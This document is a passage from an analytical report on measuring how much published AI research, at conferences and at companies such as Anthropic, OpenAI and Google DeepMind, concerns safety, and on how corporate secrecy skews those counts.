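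They also found that 37% of the safety papers have abstracts that do not describe any harm, which counts against the vocabulary explanation for those papers. A paper on how a model represents numbers, for instance, can count as safety research because of its subject, even if it never mentions a danger. Borrowed warnings about harm cannot explain why these papers were classed as safety research, although borrowed terms such as "alignment" still could.

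A topic can also lose the safety label. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard way to build chatbots. The number of arXiv papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences that year, so including or excluding RLHF papers could change a count considerably. A classifier based on safety motives will leave out most routine RLHF papers, while one based on technique will count them. "Human feedback" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords, so many of these papers would at least have reached their second filter.

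To test whether the rise comes from borrowed vocabulary, researchers could ask readers to classify papers from 2020 and 2025 using only the methods and results, with dates and stated motives removed. If the readers found a much smaller rise than the classifiers did, changes in wording would probably explain the difference. Silva and Oduro plan to classify some papers again from their full texts, which would be a start. Researchers could also look up the earlier work of people who published safety papers in 2024 and 2025, since someone who had written about robustness for years is more likely to have relabeled the same kind of work than someone new to research.

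### Did language-model papers fill the conferences?

The narrow definition covers highly capable systems, which in recent years has mostly meant language models. If a fixed proportion of language-model papers are about safety, the safety share will rise as such papers take up more of a conference. An invented example shows how large the effect could be:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers as a share of the conference | 5% | 50% |
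| Safety share among language-model papers | 10% | 10% |
| Safety share among other papers | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall safety share | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The overall share rises fivefold here even though language-model researchers are no more interested in safety than before. The extra safety papers are real, so the rise is a reliable guide to how much safety research exists, but it would mislead someone who used it to judge researchers' priorities.

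The jump at the conferences in 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT, fits this explanation. The explanation can account for less of the rise in the wider literature. Language-model papers were only about 7% of ETO's AI articles from 2019 to 2024, and ETO's yearly safety share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, before most of those papers appeared.

A direct test is already possible with ETO's free dataset, which is updated monthly and labels individual papers in the OpenAlex index as being about AI, AI safety or large language models. The test would calculate the yearly safety share among language-model papers and among the rest. If both stayed flat while the overall share rose, a change in the mix of papers would explain the rise. Limiting the same calculation to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would show how much of the gap between these conferences and the wider literature remains when one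 classifier labels both. The classifier's errors would still affect the results, and they may differ between language-model papers and the rest.

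## How much of each leading company's published research is about safety?

About 16% of the papers on generative AI that five leading companies published from 2020 to early 2025 were about safety, compared with 12% at six American universities. This combined figure is the best available, and nobody has published a reliable one for each company. Most studies of single companies count only the safety papers, but together they suggest that safety makes up a much larger part of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish than of what Google publishes.

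### Five companies and six universities

The pooled figure comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), which compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and leaves out work that companies publish only on their own websites, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites. This gave them 9,439 papers.

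They found the safety papers in two steps. First, they kept the papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which was about half of them. A language model then rejected around two thirds of those, leaving 1,178. They defined safety broadly, as any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, including work on privacy, policy and products already on the market.

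For most of their results, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among institutions according to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half the citations. The shares come out much the same with or without this adjustment:

| | Safety papers | All generative-AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, whole papers | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
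| Universities, whole papers | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Companies, divided by authorship | 255 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, divided by authorship | 438 | 3,578 | 12.2% |

They give the last two shares as 16% and 12%. The "All Generative AI" row in their tables leaves out the safety papers, so dividing the safety row by it would give 20% for the companies instead of 16%.

These shares are higher than the roughly 6% found in the two language-model counts of leading conferences in 2025. The corpus contains only papers on generative AI, and the definition includes research on bias and reliability that falls into other classes in those counts.

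Strauss and colleagues show each company's safety papers in a chart but do not print the totals. They do print totals for all generative-AI research:

| Company | Generative-AI papers | Share of the five companies' papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 63% | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 24% | 11,973 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 4% | 12,584 | 196 |
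| OpenAI | 64 | 4% | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 4% | 8,127 | 131 |

Google wrote 63% of the corporate papers, so the companies' 16% safety share mostly reflects Google's research. Anthropic and OpenAI together wrote only 8%, but they could still account for much of the gap between companies and universities. If half of their 126 papers were about safety, the safety share at the other three companies would be about 14%, not far above the universities' 12%.

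Meta's total is probably much too low. The study did not collect papers from Meta's website, and it credits the company with only 64 generative-AI papers on any subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 124 articles on safety alone with a Meta author between 2019 and 2024. The Observatory counts joint papers in full and covers all kinds of AI, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

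The companies' lead is larger in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. For generative AI as a whole, Google has more citations than the top four universities combined. But a single paper can change these totals a lot. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters.

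The labels are hard to assess, because the study reports neither precision nor recall and names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places. In 2026, Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *IEEE Access*. It calls the same 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research instead of safety research, a fairer name for such a broad category.

### Research on products after release

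Strauss and colleagues were more interested in the topics of the safety papers than in their share of research. They sorted the papers into eight categories and found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias is far more prominent at the universities. Companies have published little on policy, on the safety of AI agents, or on how released products affect the people who use them.

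To measure the neglect of released products, they searched all the generative-AI papers for keywords in eight areas where they think the stakes are high:

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Papers they class as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
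| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

In total, 67 company papers (4% of their output) and 217 university papers (6%) matched, so the universities did not do much better overall. The gap was widest in medicine and misinformation, while companies wrote relatively more than universities about hallucinations and errors. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

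The keywords probably miss many relevant papers. The study's medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so an abstract that mentions only patients and diagnoses would not match. This lowers the figures for universities as well as companies.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary from the AI Disclosures Project, where the study's authors work, wrongly says that 96% of companies' *safety* research stops at concerns that arise before release. As a rough correction, if the percentages in the table's last column apply equally to companies and universities, about 32 of the company papers in these areas are safety papers, which is 12% of the companies' 255.

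Even 12% is a small part of the total, so the basic finding still holds. It is also consistent with a separate check, in which Strauss and colleagues used two language models to assess the papers on testing and evaluation and found that only 15–35% dealt substantially with systems in use.

Commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction are two proposed explanations for why companies publish little research on harm from their own products. Companies have little reason to publicise such harm, and outsiders who might study it cannot see the usage records. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of papers cannot distinguish between them. A company that studies its released products closely and keeps the results private would look the same in these data as one that does not study its products.

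### Which safety problems companies chose

Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked only at safety papers in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, provided that the work could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found the papers by reading the companies' websites and by searching arXiv for titles that contained safety terms. Then they sorted them by hand:

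| Topic | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or intentions | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical guarantees | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
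| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw) | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of several interacting systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

These figures are shares of the safety papers, not of everything each company published. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv only for safety terms, so they did not collect the companies' other papers.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* breaks down its 80 papers by company only in a chart. According to the text, Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, but the total for that topic is given as 17 in one place and 19 in another. The study's first version included only 61 papers because a bug in the code had left out the rest.

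The corrected list was still incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post introducing the study, the DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had missed about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. He listed three papers and two blog posts, and two more papers that would count under a looser definition. Delaney replied that the papers' titles contained none of the search terms and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. Adding them by hand would have been unfair to the other companies, whose missing papers nobody had listed.

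Conmy also pointed out that the study counted Anthropic's informal updates on its interpretability research but not DeepMind's comparable blog posts. Delaney replied that Anthropic's website called the updates papers, and that he preferred to let each company decide what a paper was. That approach favours companies that use the word freely. In the study's count, Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, or 63%. With Conmy's additions, its share would fall to between 46% and 55%.

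### Why companies might prefer some topics

Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stand to gain from researching each topic, partly to account for unpublished work and to predict what companies would study next. They looked at effects on a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products.

Human feedback does well on all three, because training a chatbot on people's ratings makes it more helpful, less likely to offend and less likely to produce illegal material. The researchers expected companies to favour methods like this, which already work, over ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate might eventually help people supervise very capable systems, but it does little for today's products.

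Companies have mixed incentives to research interpretability. Few customers would notice progress, but it could attract talented researchers and help a company design better models. If a law requires companies to explain their systems' decisions, a company that understands its models will have an advantage, but progress could also encourage governments to pass such a law. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggested that the large number of interpretability papers might be due more to Anthropic's history and values than to incentives shared by all companies.

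Companies also gain from developing safety tests, because regulators increasingly ask for them and a company that designs its own can make them easy to pass. The study therefore recommends that other organisations work on tests too, regardless of how many papers companies publish. Research on power-seeking, by contrast, could make products less useful. An AI system that runs a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, the same traits that worry people who study power-seeking.

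The study concluded that three topics would probably progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting systems. One commenter, who got no reply, asked why control was not on the list, since the study had found no papers on it and companies seemed to have little reason to pursue it.

This explanation fits the counts fairly well, but the incentives it describes are inferences about how a company would behave. Those incentives may also have changed since July 2024, when the data end.

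### Posts and papers on company websites

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) is the only study that estimates a separate safety share for each of several companies. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication list, which starts in 2023. He used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a smooth curve to each company's results.

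Finke's curves show a clear fall in the share of Anthropic's published research that is about safety, a rise at OpenAI and a slight rise at DeepMind, but Finke does not give the percentages. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from its work up to about 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI might rank equally if judged only on their recent output.

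The numbers are small for such a strong conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so relabelling one post changes a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, the change is six points. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. Titles can also be poor guides to a paper's subject. For example, "Putting up Bumpers" is an alignment proposal by Anthropic researchers.

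Commenters on the post raised two more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. The commenter listed 15 items that appeared only there, including work on lie detection and on models that pretend to be aligned. Most date from 2025, so leaving them out lowers Anthropic's share mainly at the end of the period. For example, if the main blog had 30 posts in a year and 12 of them (40%) were about safety, adding 12 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the share to 24 out of 42, or 57%. Such an omission could produce much of the decline Finke found. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog, and published the model's labels so that others could check them.

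The second problem is that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with chatbots. These papers increase its total and so lower its safety share, while Anthropic and OpenAI have few papers like them. If 23 of DeepMind's 233 papers were about safety and 80 were about science, its safety share would be 10% with the science papers and 15% without them.

Finke asked whether removing papers on other subjects would solve the problem. The commenter thought it wouldn't, because companies rarely publish the research that improves their best language models. Finke had expected successful results to become public within about six months.

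Finke had already warned that the companies' outputs were not directly comparable. A paper in DeepMind's index is less significant than a post on the front page of a company's website, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about its posts than Anthropic. Anthropic's safety share could also have fallen without any cut in safety research, if its product teams began to publish more. Finke suggested using preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors.

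### How the rules for credit change the ranking

A company's position also depends on how a study credits joint work. For example, a hypothetical paper with ten authors could have a first author at a university, two others at DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and be listed on neither company's website.

| Rule | Credit to DeepMind | Credit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One paper for every organisation with an author (ETO) | 1 | 1 |
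| A fraction based on authorship (Strauss and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only if the company's staff led the work | 0 | 0 |
| Company website or first author (Delaney and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Company website only (Finke) | 0 | 0 |

An organisation's rank in the AI Safety Research Tracker depends on how papers are credited. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. But DeepMind led only 42 of its papers, or about 39%, which places it behind the MATS training programme and the Mila institute. On the rest, its staff contributed to projects led elsewhere, often as mentors.

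Both rankings can misstate a company's contribution. Counting any author gives a company full credit for a paper to which one employee contributed very little. The tracker's rule for lead organisations can give companies too little credit, because it can treat a training programme as the leader even when a paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company must have led the work through its own authors. Mentors at companies may therefore have contributed a good deal to some of MATS's papers.

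### Counts of research on extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year and counts their safety publications as part of the evidence. It includes only research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, such as work on interpretability, dangerous capabilities, or supervising very capable systems. It excludes research on hallucinations, along with the reports companies publish when they release a model.

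The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives totals up to 8 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) extends them to 31 May 2026 and adds Mistral, a European developer:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (five months) | Total | Total in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 30 |
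| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Most of the entries up to July 2025 come from a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman made for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitored the companies. Stein-Perlman says in his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that he mostly ignored collaborations, including papers by MATS participants. This helps explain why DeepMind has only 40 papers in the index but 107 in the tracker, although the tracker also covers more years.

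Stein-Perlman thought smaller companies deserved more credit for the same amount of research, but he found company size too hard to measure. He also planned to have safety researchers score every paper for quality, but dropped the plan because he expected trouble finding enough of them. The index therefore gives paper counts that aren't adjusted for company size or quality. These counts are one of four indicators that its reviewers use to grade plans for extreme risks. Even Anthropic, which had the most papers, received a D+ in that part of the 2026 index.

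ETO's company table looks completely different, because it counts robustness, fairness and explainability research on any AI system:

| Company | ETO, broad definition, 2019–2024 | Future of Life Institute, extreme risks, 2023–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 40 (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 326 | not covered |
| IBM | 241 | not covered |
| Amazon | 194 | not covered |
| Tencent | 162 | not covered |
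| Alibaba | 125 | 4 |
| Meta | 124 | 9 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | not covered |
| Nvidia | 83 | not covered |
| Baidu | 76 | not covered |
| OpenAI | 76 or fewer | 28 |
| Anthropic | 76 or fewer | 46 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not in ETO's top ten, so each has at most 76 articles. Both rank below Bosch, a German engineering and car parts company. Anthropic has more than ten times as many papers as Alibaba in the Institute's count, but in ETO's count Alibaba has well over 1.5 times as many as Anthropic.

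ETO's method may also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because the corpus consists of indexed articles and Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own websites. But ETO's definition of safety probably matters more. It includes research on unreliable predictions, which large companies that use AI in shopping, payments or cars have good reasons to study. The Institute's definition excludes most of that research.

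### Company by company

A rough comparison of shares is possible for three companies. The table divides two counts of their safety papers by the number of generative-AI papers that Strauss and colleagues credit to them:

| Company | Generative-AI papers | Conference safety papers per 100 | Extreme-risk papers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 11 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 116 | 44 |
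| Anthropic | 62 | 82 | 74 |

These ratios aren't the share of each company's papers that are about safety, because the two counts cover different years and credit joint papers differently. That is how OpenAI's ratio can exceed 100. But the gap between Google and the other two companies is too large for such differences to explain easily. The 969 papers include research from the rest of Google, while the safety counts cover only DeepMind. Yet even if DeepMind wrote just a third of the 969, its ratios would be 33 and 12, less than half those of either other company.

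**Anthropic** probably devotes a larger share of its published research to safety than Google does, but its lead over OpenAI is uncertain because its ratio is higher than OpenAI's for extreme-risk papers and lower for conference papers. The trend is also unclear. Finke found that Anthropic's safety share fell, whereas the Future of Life Institute found that its yearly output of safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Both could be right if Anthropic's other publications grew faster than its safety research. However, Finke's analysis left out the alignment blog, which is at least as good an explanation for the falling share. Until someone repeats the analysis with the blog included, there is no good evidence that Anthropic's share has fallen.

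**OpenAI** does better in these counts than its reputation suggests. Finke found that a rising share of its research was about safety, while the Institute counted 12 safety papers in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The three-paper difference is too small to show a decline, and OpenAI's total output may also have changed.

**Google DeepMind** appears on more safety papers at the three conferences than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are a small part of its very large output. The Institute's yearly count fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, then reached 7 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 17 a year. Finke found a slight rise in DeepMind's share. Neither result establishes a trend, and the share depends heavily on whether a study includes DeepMind's scientific papers.

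**Microsoft** ranks second, behind Google, in ETO's broad count, and Strauss and colleagues attribute 369 generative-AI papers to it. The Institute does not cover Microsoft, so much less is known about its research on extreme risks.

**Meta** has published a fair amount of safety research in the broad sense but very little on extreme risks. Even a rough ratio of its safety papers to its other papers would be misleading, because the study that could have counted the others did not search Meta's website.

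The same contrast is sharper for Alibaba, which has 125 papers under the broad definition and four under the narrow one. Tencent and Baidu are also prominent in the broad count. The Institute does not grade them, which could partly explain their low profile in discussions of extreme risk.

**xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral** published nothing on extreme risks between 2023 and May 2026, if the Institute's list is complete, so their share under that definition is zero. They are the only developers whose share can be calculated without knowing their total output. They may still have done safety work. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products, and Z.ai says that it monitors how its staff use its models. The index found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

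## Have AI companies stopped publishing, and what does that do to the safety share?

The leading AI companies still publish a lot of research, but since 2023 they have held back much of the work that improves their best models. They have been more willing to publish safety research. Paper counts therefore probably overstate how much of these companies' research is about safety, and safety's share of their papers can rise even when its share of all their research is falling. Outsiders can't tell how large the error is without knowing how much finished research each company hasn't published.

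### How the companies changed their policies

Years before it began publishing less, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. In the charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI also said it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. If a company followed this plan, safety's share of its papers would rise even if its mix of research stayed the same.

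The clearest break came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). The report gave the model's scores on dozens of exams and explained how OpenAI had predicted some of its performance from much smaller models. But it left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. It cited safety, as the charter had, and added competition as a new reason to publish less. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

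Google had started to limit publication a month earlier, in February 2023. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, had encouraged staff to publish as much as they could, but three months after the release of ChatGPT he told them to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google would now release a paper only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its own products. One of its concerns was that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published.

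Anthropic's stated policy was stricter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted the company's research into three kinds: capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether systems really are aligned and how well the training methods work). The company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. By February 2024 the reason had changed. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research but was holding back its capabilities findings for competitive reasons.

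Albergotti described Meta as the only leading company that still made its research public. He had also asked the unnamed chief executive of a major AI company whether the firm would publish papers on its discoveries, and the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further, the Financial Times reported in 2025. The company now reviews papers more strictly and imposes a six-month delay on work it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Current and former staff told the Financial Times that they could publish some papers only after a delay and others not at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The restrictions apply to papers that would reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of models.

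OpenAI and Anthropic both put their policies in writing, so the evidence about them is mostly first-hand. The evidence about Google comes from people who spoke to reporters, but two newspapers reported the same kind of change two years apart, and Google had an obvious commercial reason to make it.

### How much do they still publish?

Older technology companies publish far more papers than the startups that compete with them. Strauss and colleagues credited Google with nearly eight times as many generative-AI papers as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The companies' own lists showed a similar gap in 2023. Google Research's website had nearly 500 studies from 2019 onwards, or roughly 120 a year. OpenAI's archive had 161 papers going back to 2016, or about 23 a year, according to Fox Business. (Finke's analysis of company websites used only 59 OpenAI posts, so it must have missed most of those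 papers.)

Google has many more researchers than the startups, so this gap does not show that the startups are more secretive. A fair comparison would use papers per researcher.

A ranking based on leading AI conferences looks even worse for the startups, but it is hard to trust. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the ten companies with the most papers, from Microsoft Research Asia with 612 and Alibaba with 544 down to Amazon with 21. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, which would mean that each had at most 21. Yet the AI Safety Research Tracker found 74 safety papers with an OpenAI author at three conferences. The ranking also gives Google just 57 papers. It may cover only papers that companies wrote with universities, in which case it doesn't show how much each company publishes overall.

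A company may also make many discoveries while publishing few papers. *Who is leading in AI?* compares companies on several measures, including publications, citations and new algorithms, and finds that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large fraction of the algorithms behind today's language models. Outsiders could credit these companies because they had described their methods. If a company now makes an equally important discovery and keeps it secret, this kind of comparison won't include it.

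All these totals combine several years, so they cannot show whether publishing has fallen. Yearly figures are available for one type of safety research, work on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute counted 22 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined in 2023 and 38 in 2025. This increase came while the companies were restricting publication of other work. They may have done more research on extreme risks, or they may have published a larger share of it.

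### What the companies leave out

A company can also keep publishing papers while putting less in them. Daniel Zhang, who manages policy work at Stanford HAI, told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many AI papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. The GPT-4 report is an example, but it still counts as one publication, the same as a paper with enough detail for other researchers to rebuild the model it describes.

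For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, risks and economic effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the scoring criteria in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half. Midjourney and xAI got 14 points each. If Alibaba and DeepSeek got between 15 and 35 each, the other nine companies would have averaged between 47 and 51. Adding these four companies would then account for roughly half of the 18-point drop.

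Scores for individual companies avoid that problem, although the new criteria still affect them. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4, so it was no longer the exception that Albergotti had described. Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can sell AI without being secretive.

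The trend seems to have continued. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). According to the report, the leading companies have stopped disclosing parameter counts, although outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training.

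Most of these missing details concern how to build a capable model, which suggests that the companies guard capabilities research most closely. But the transparency index also found the whole industry secretive about how people use its models and how the models affect society, subjects that can count as safety under a broad definition.

### How withheld research changes the share

The publication rate is the fraction of finished research of a given kind that an organisation makes public. If *s* is safety's true share of a company's research, *a* is the publication rate of its safety work and *b* is the publication rate of everything else, then

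published share = s·a ÷ (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

The top of the fraction is the safety work that the company publishes, and the bottom is all the work it publishes. An invented company with 100 finished projects, each of which would make one paper, shows what happens when the rates change:

| | Safety projects | Safety papers | Other projects | Other papers | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
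| It publishes 80% of everything | 10 | 8 | 90 | 72 | 10% |
| It cuts other work to 20% | 10 | 8 | 90 | 18 | 31% |
| It also halves its safety research | 5 | 4 | 95 | 19 | 17% |
| It publishes 20% of everything | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 | 10% |

In the second row, the company keeps more of its capabilities research secret, which triples the safety share of its published papers even though it does the same amount of safety research as before. In the third row, it has halved its safety research, but the published share is still higher than at the start. Someone who saw only the papers would conclude that the company had become more interested in safety.

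The last row shows that secrecy as such does no harm to the estimate. What matters is the ratio of the two rates, which is easiest to see with odds, the number of safety papers for each paper on something else:

published odds = true odds × (a ÷ b)

In the second row the true odds are 10 to 90 and the ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the published odds are 40 to 90, or 31%. The same equation can be run backwards to find the true share from a published one. The table does this for the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found at five companies and for an invented company whose papers are half about safety:

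| Safety rate ÷ rate for other work | True share if 16% of papers are about safety | True share if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 67% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 42% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% |

None of the companies' statements gives the share of safety research or capabilities research that the company publishes. If Anthropic follows its stated policy, it publishes nearly all of its safety research and a much smaller share of its capabilities research, so the first share could plausibly be 4 or even 10 times the second. The ratio is probably smaller for Google, which still publishes a lot of non-safety research.

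Safety made up 16% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities', but the companies' lead could come from what they choose to publish. If universities publish all kinds of research at the same rate, and companies are only 1.4 times as likely to publish a safety project as any other, then the true share is 12% for both. Given what the companies have said about their publishing policies, the 16% is poor evidence that they put a larger part of their research into safety than universities do.

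The formula depends on what counts as safety. Anthropic's middle category, alignment capabilities, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic argues was safety research. Counting this work as capabilities research instead would lower Anthropic's safety share and raise its publication rate for capabilities.

### Companies with different kinds of research

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between companies, because some have more research that they are willing to publish. Google DeepMind, for example, can publish its work in the natural sciences without revealing much about Gemini.

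Suppose two companies each complete 100 projects, 10 of them about safety. Company A's other 90 projects are about improving language models, while company B's are split evenly between language models and science. Both companies publish 80% of their safety and science work and 20% of their language-model work. Company A publishes 8 safety papers and 18 others, so safety makes up 31% of its publications. Company B publishes 8 safety papers, 9 on language models and 36 on science, so its safety share is 15%. Company A looks about twice as committed to safety, even though both companies do the same amount of safety work.

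This could account for part of the gap between Google and the two startups in the company counts, but probably not all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each had several times as many safety papers per generative-AI paper as Google, and that comparison leaves out most of the science. Even so, secrecy alone could produce a gap in generative-AI research if Google publishes more of that work than the startups do.

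### Can public data answer the question?

A commenter on Finke's analysis argued that no study of public data can show how much companies care about safety, even after filtering out papers on other subjects. The commenter said that safety's share of work on the most advanced language models is what matters, and that companies keep most of that work private.

Company B supports the commenter's point. Its true safety share is 10% and its published share is 15%. If a researcher removes the 45 science projects to get a fairer comparison, the true share rises to 18% (10 of 55), but the published share rises to 47% (8 of 17). Filtering makes the estimate worse here because it removes the papers that the company publishes freely and leaves the ones it mostly keeps secret.

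Finke expected successful results to come out after about six months, and a delay of that length would distort the published safety share only slightly. Suppose a company's capabilities research grows by 50% a year and it publishes all of it six months late. The amount of capabilities work it publishes in any period is then about 82% of the amount it completes in that period. If safety work comes out at once and its true share is 10%, the published share is 12%. If capabilities research doubled every year, the published share would be 14%. Both figures are well below the 31% in the earlier example, where the company permanently withholds most of its capabilities work.

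Whether Finke or the commenter is right depends on the company. DeepMind's embargo on strategic work lasts six months, as Finke guessed, and Google's 2023 rule also described a delay. But DeepMind staff said that the company had blocked some papers altogether. Anthropic's policy had no time limit, and in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised further details only to selected outsiders. The commenter has the better case for these two startups. Finke's reply also applies only to successful results, because a company has little reason ever to publish a failed attempt to improve its models.

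Publication records could help show whether DeepMind delayed its strategic papers or blocked them. The number published should have dipped for about six months after the embargo began and then recovered if papers were only delayed, but stayed low if they were blocked. Anyone testing this would need to identify strategic papers by subject and use the dates they first appeared.

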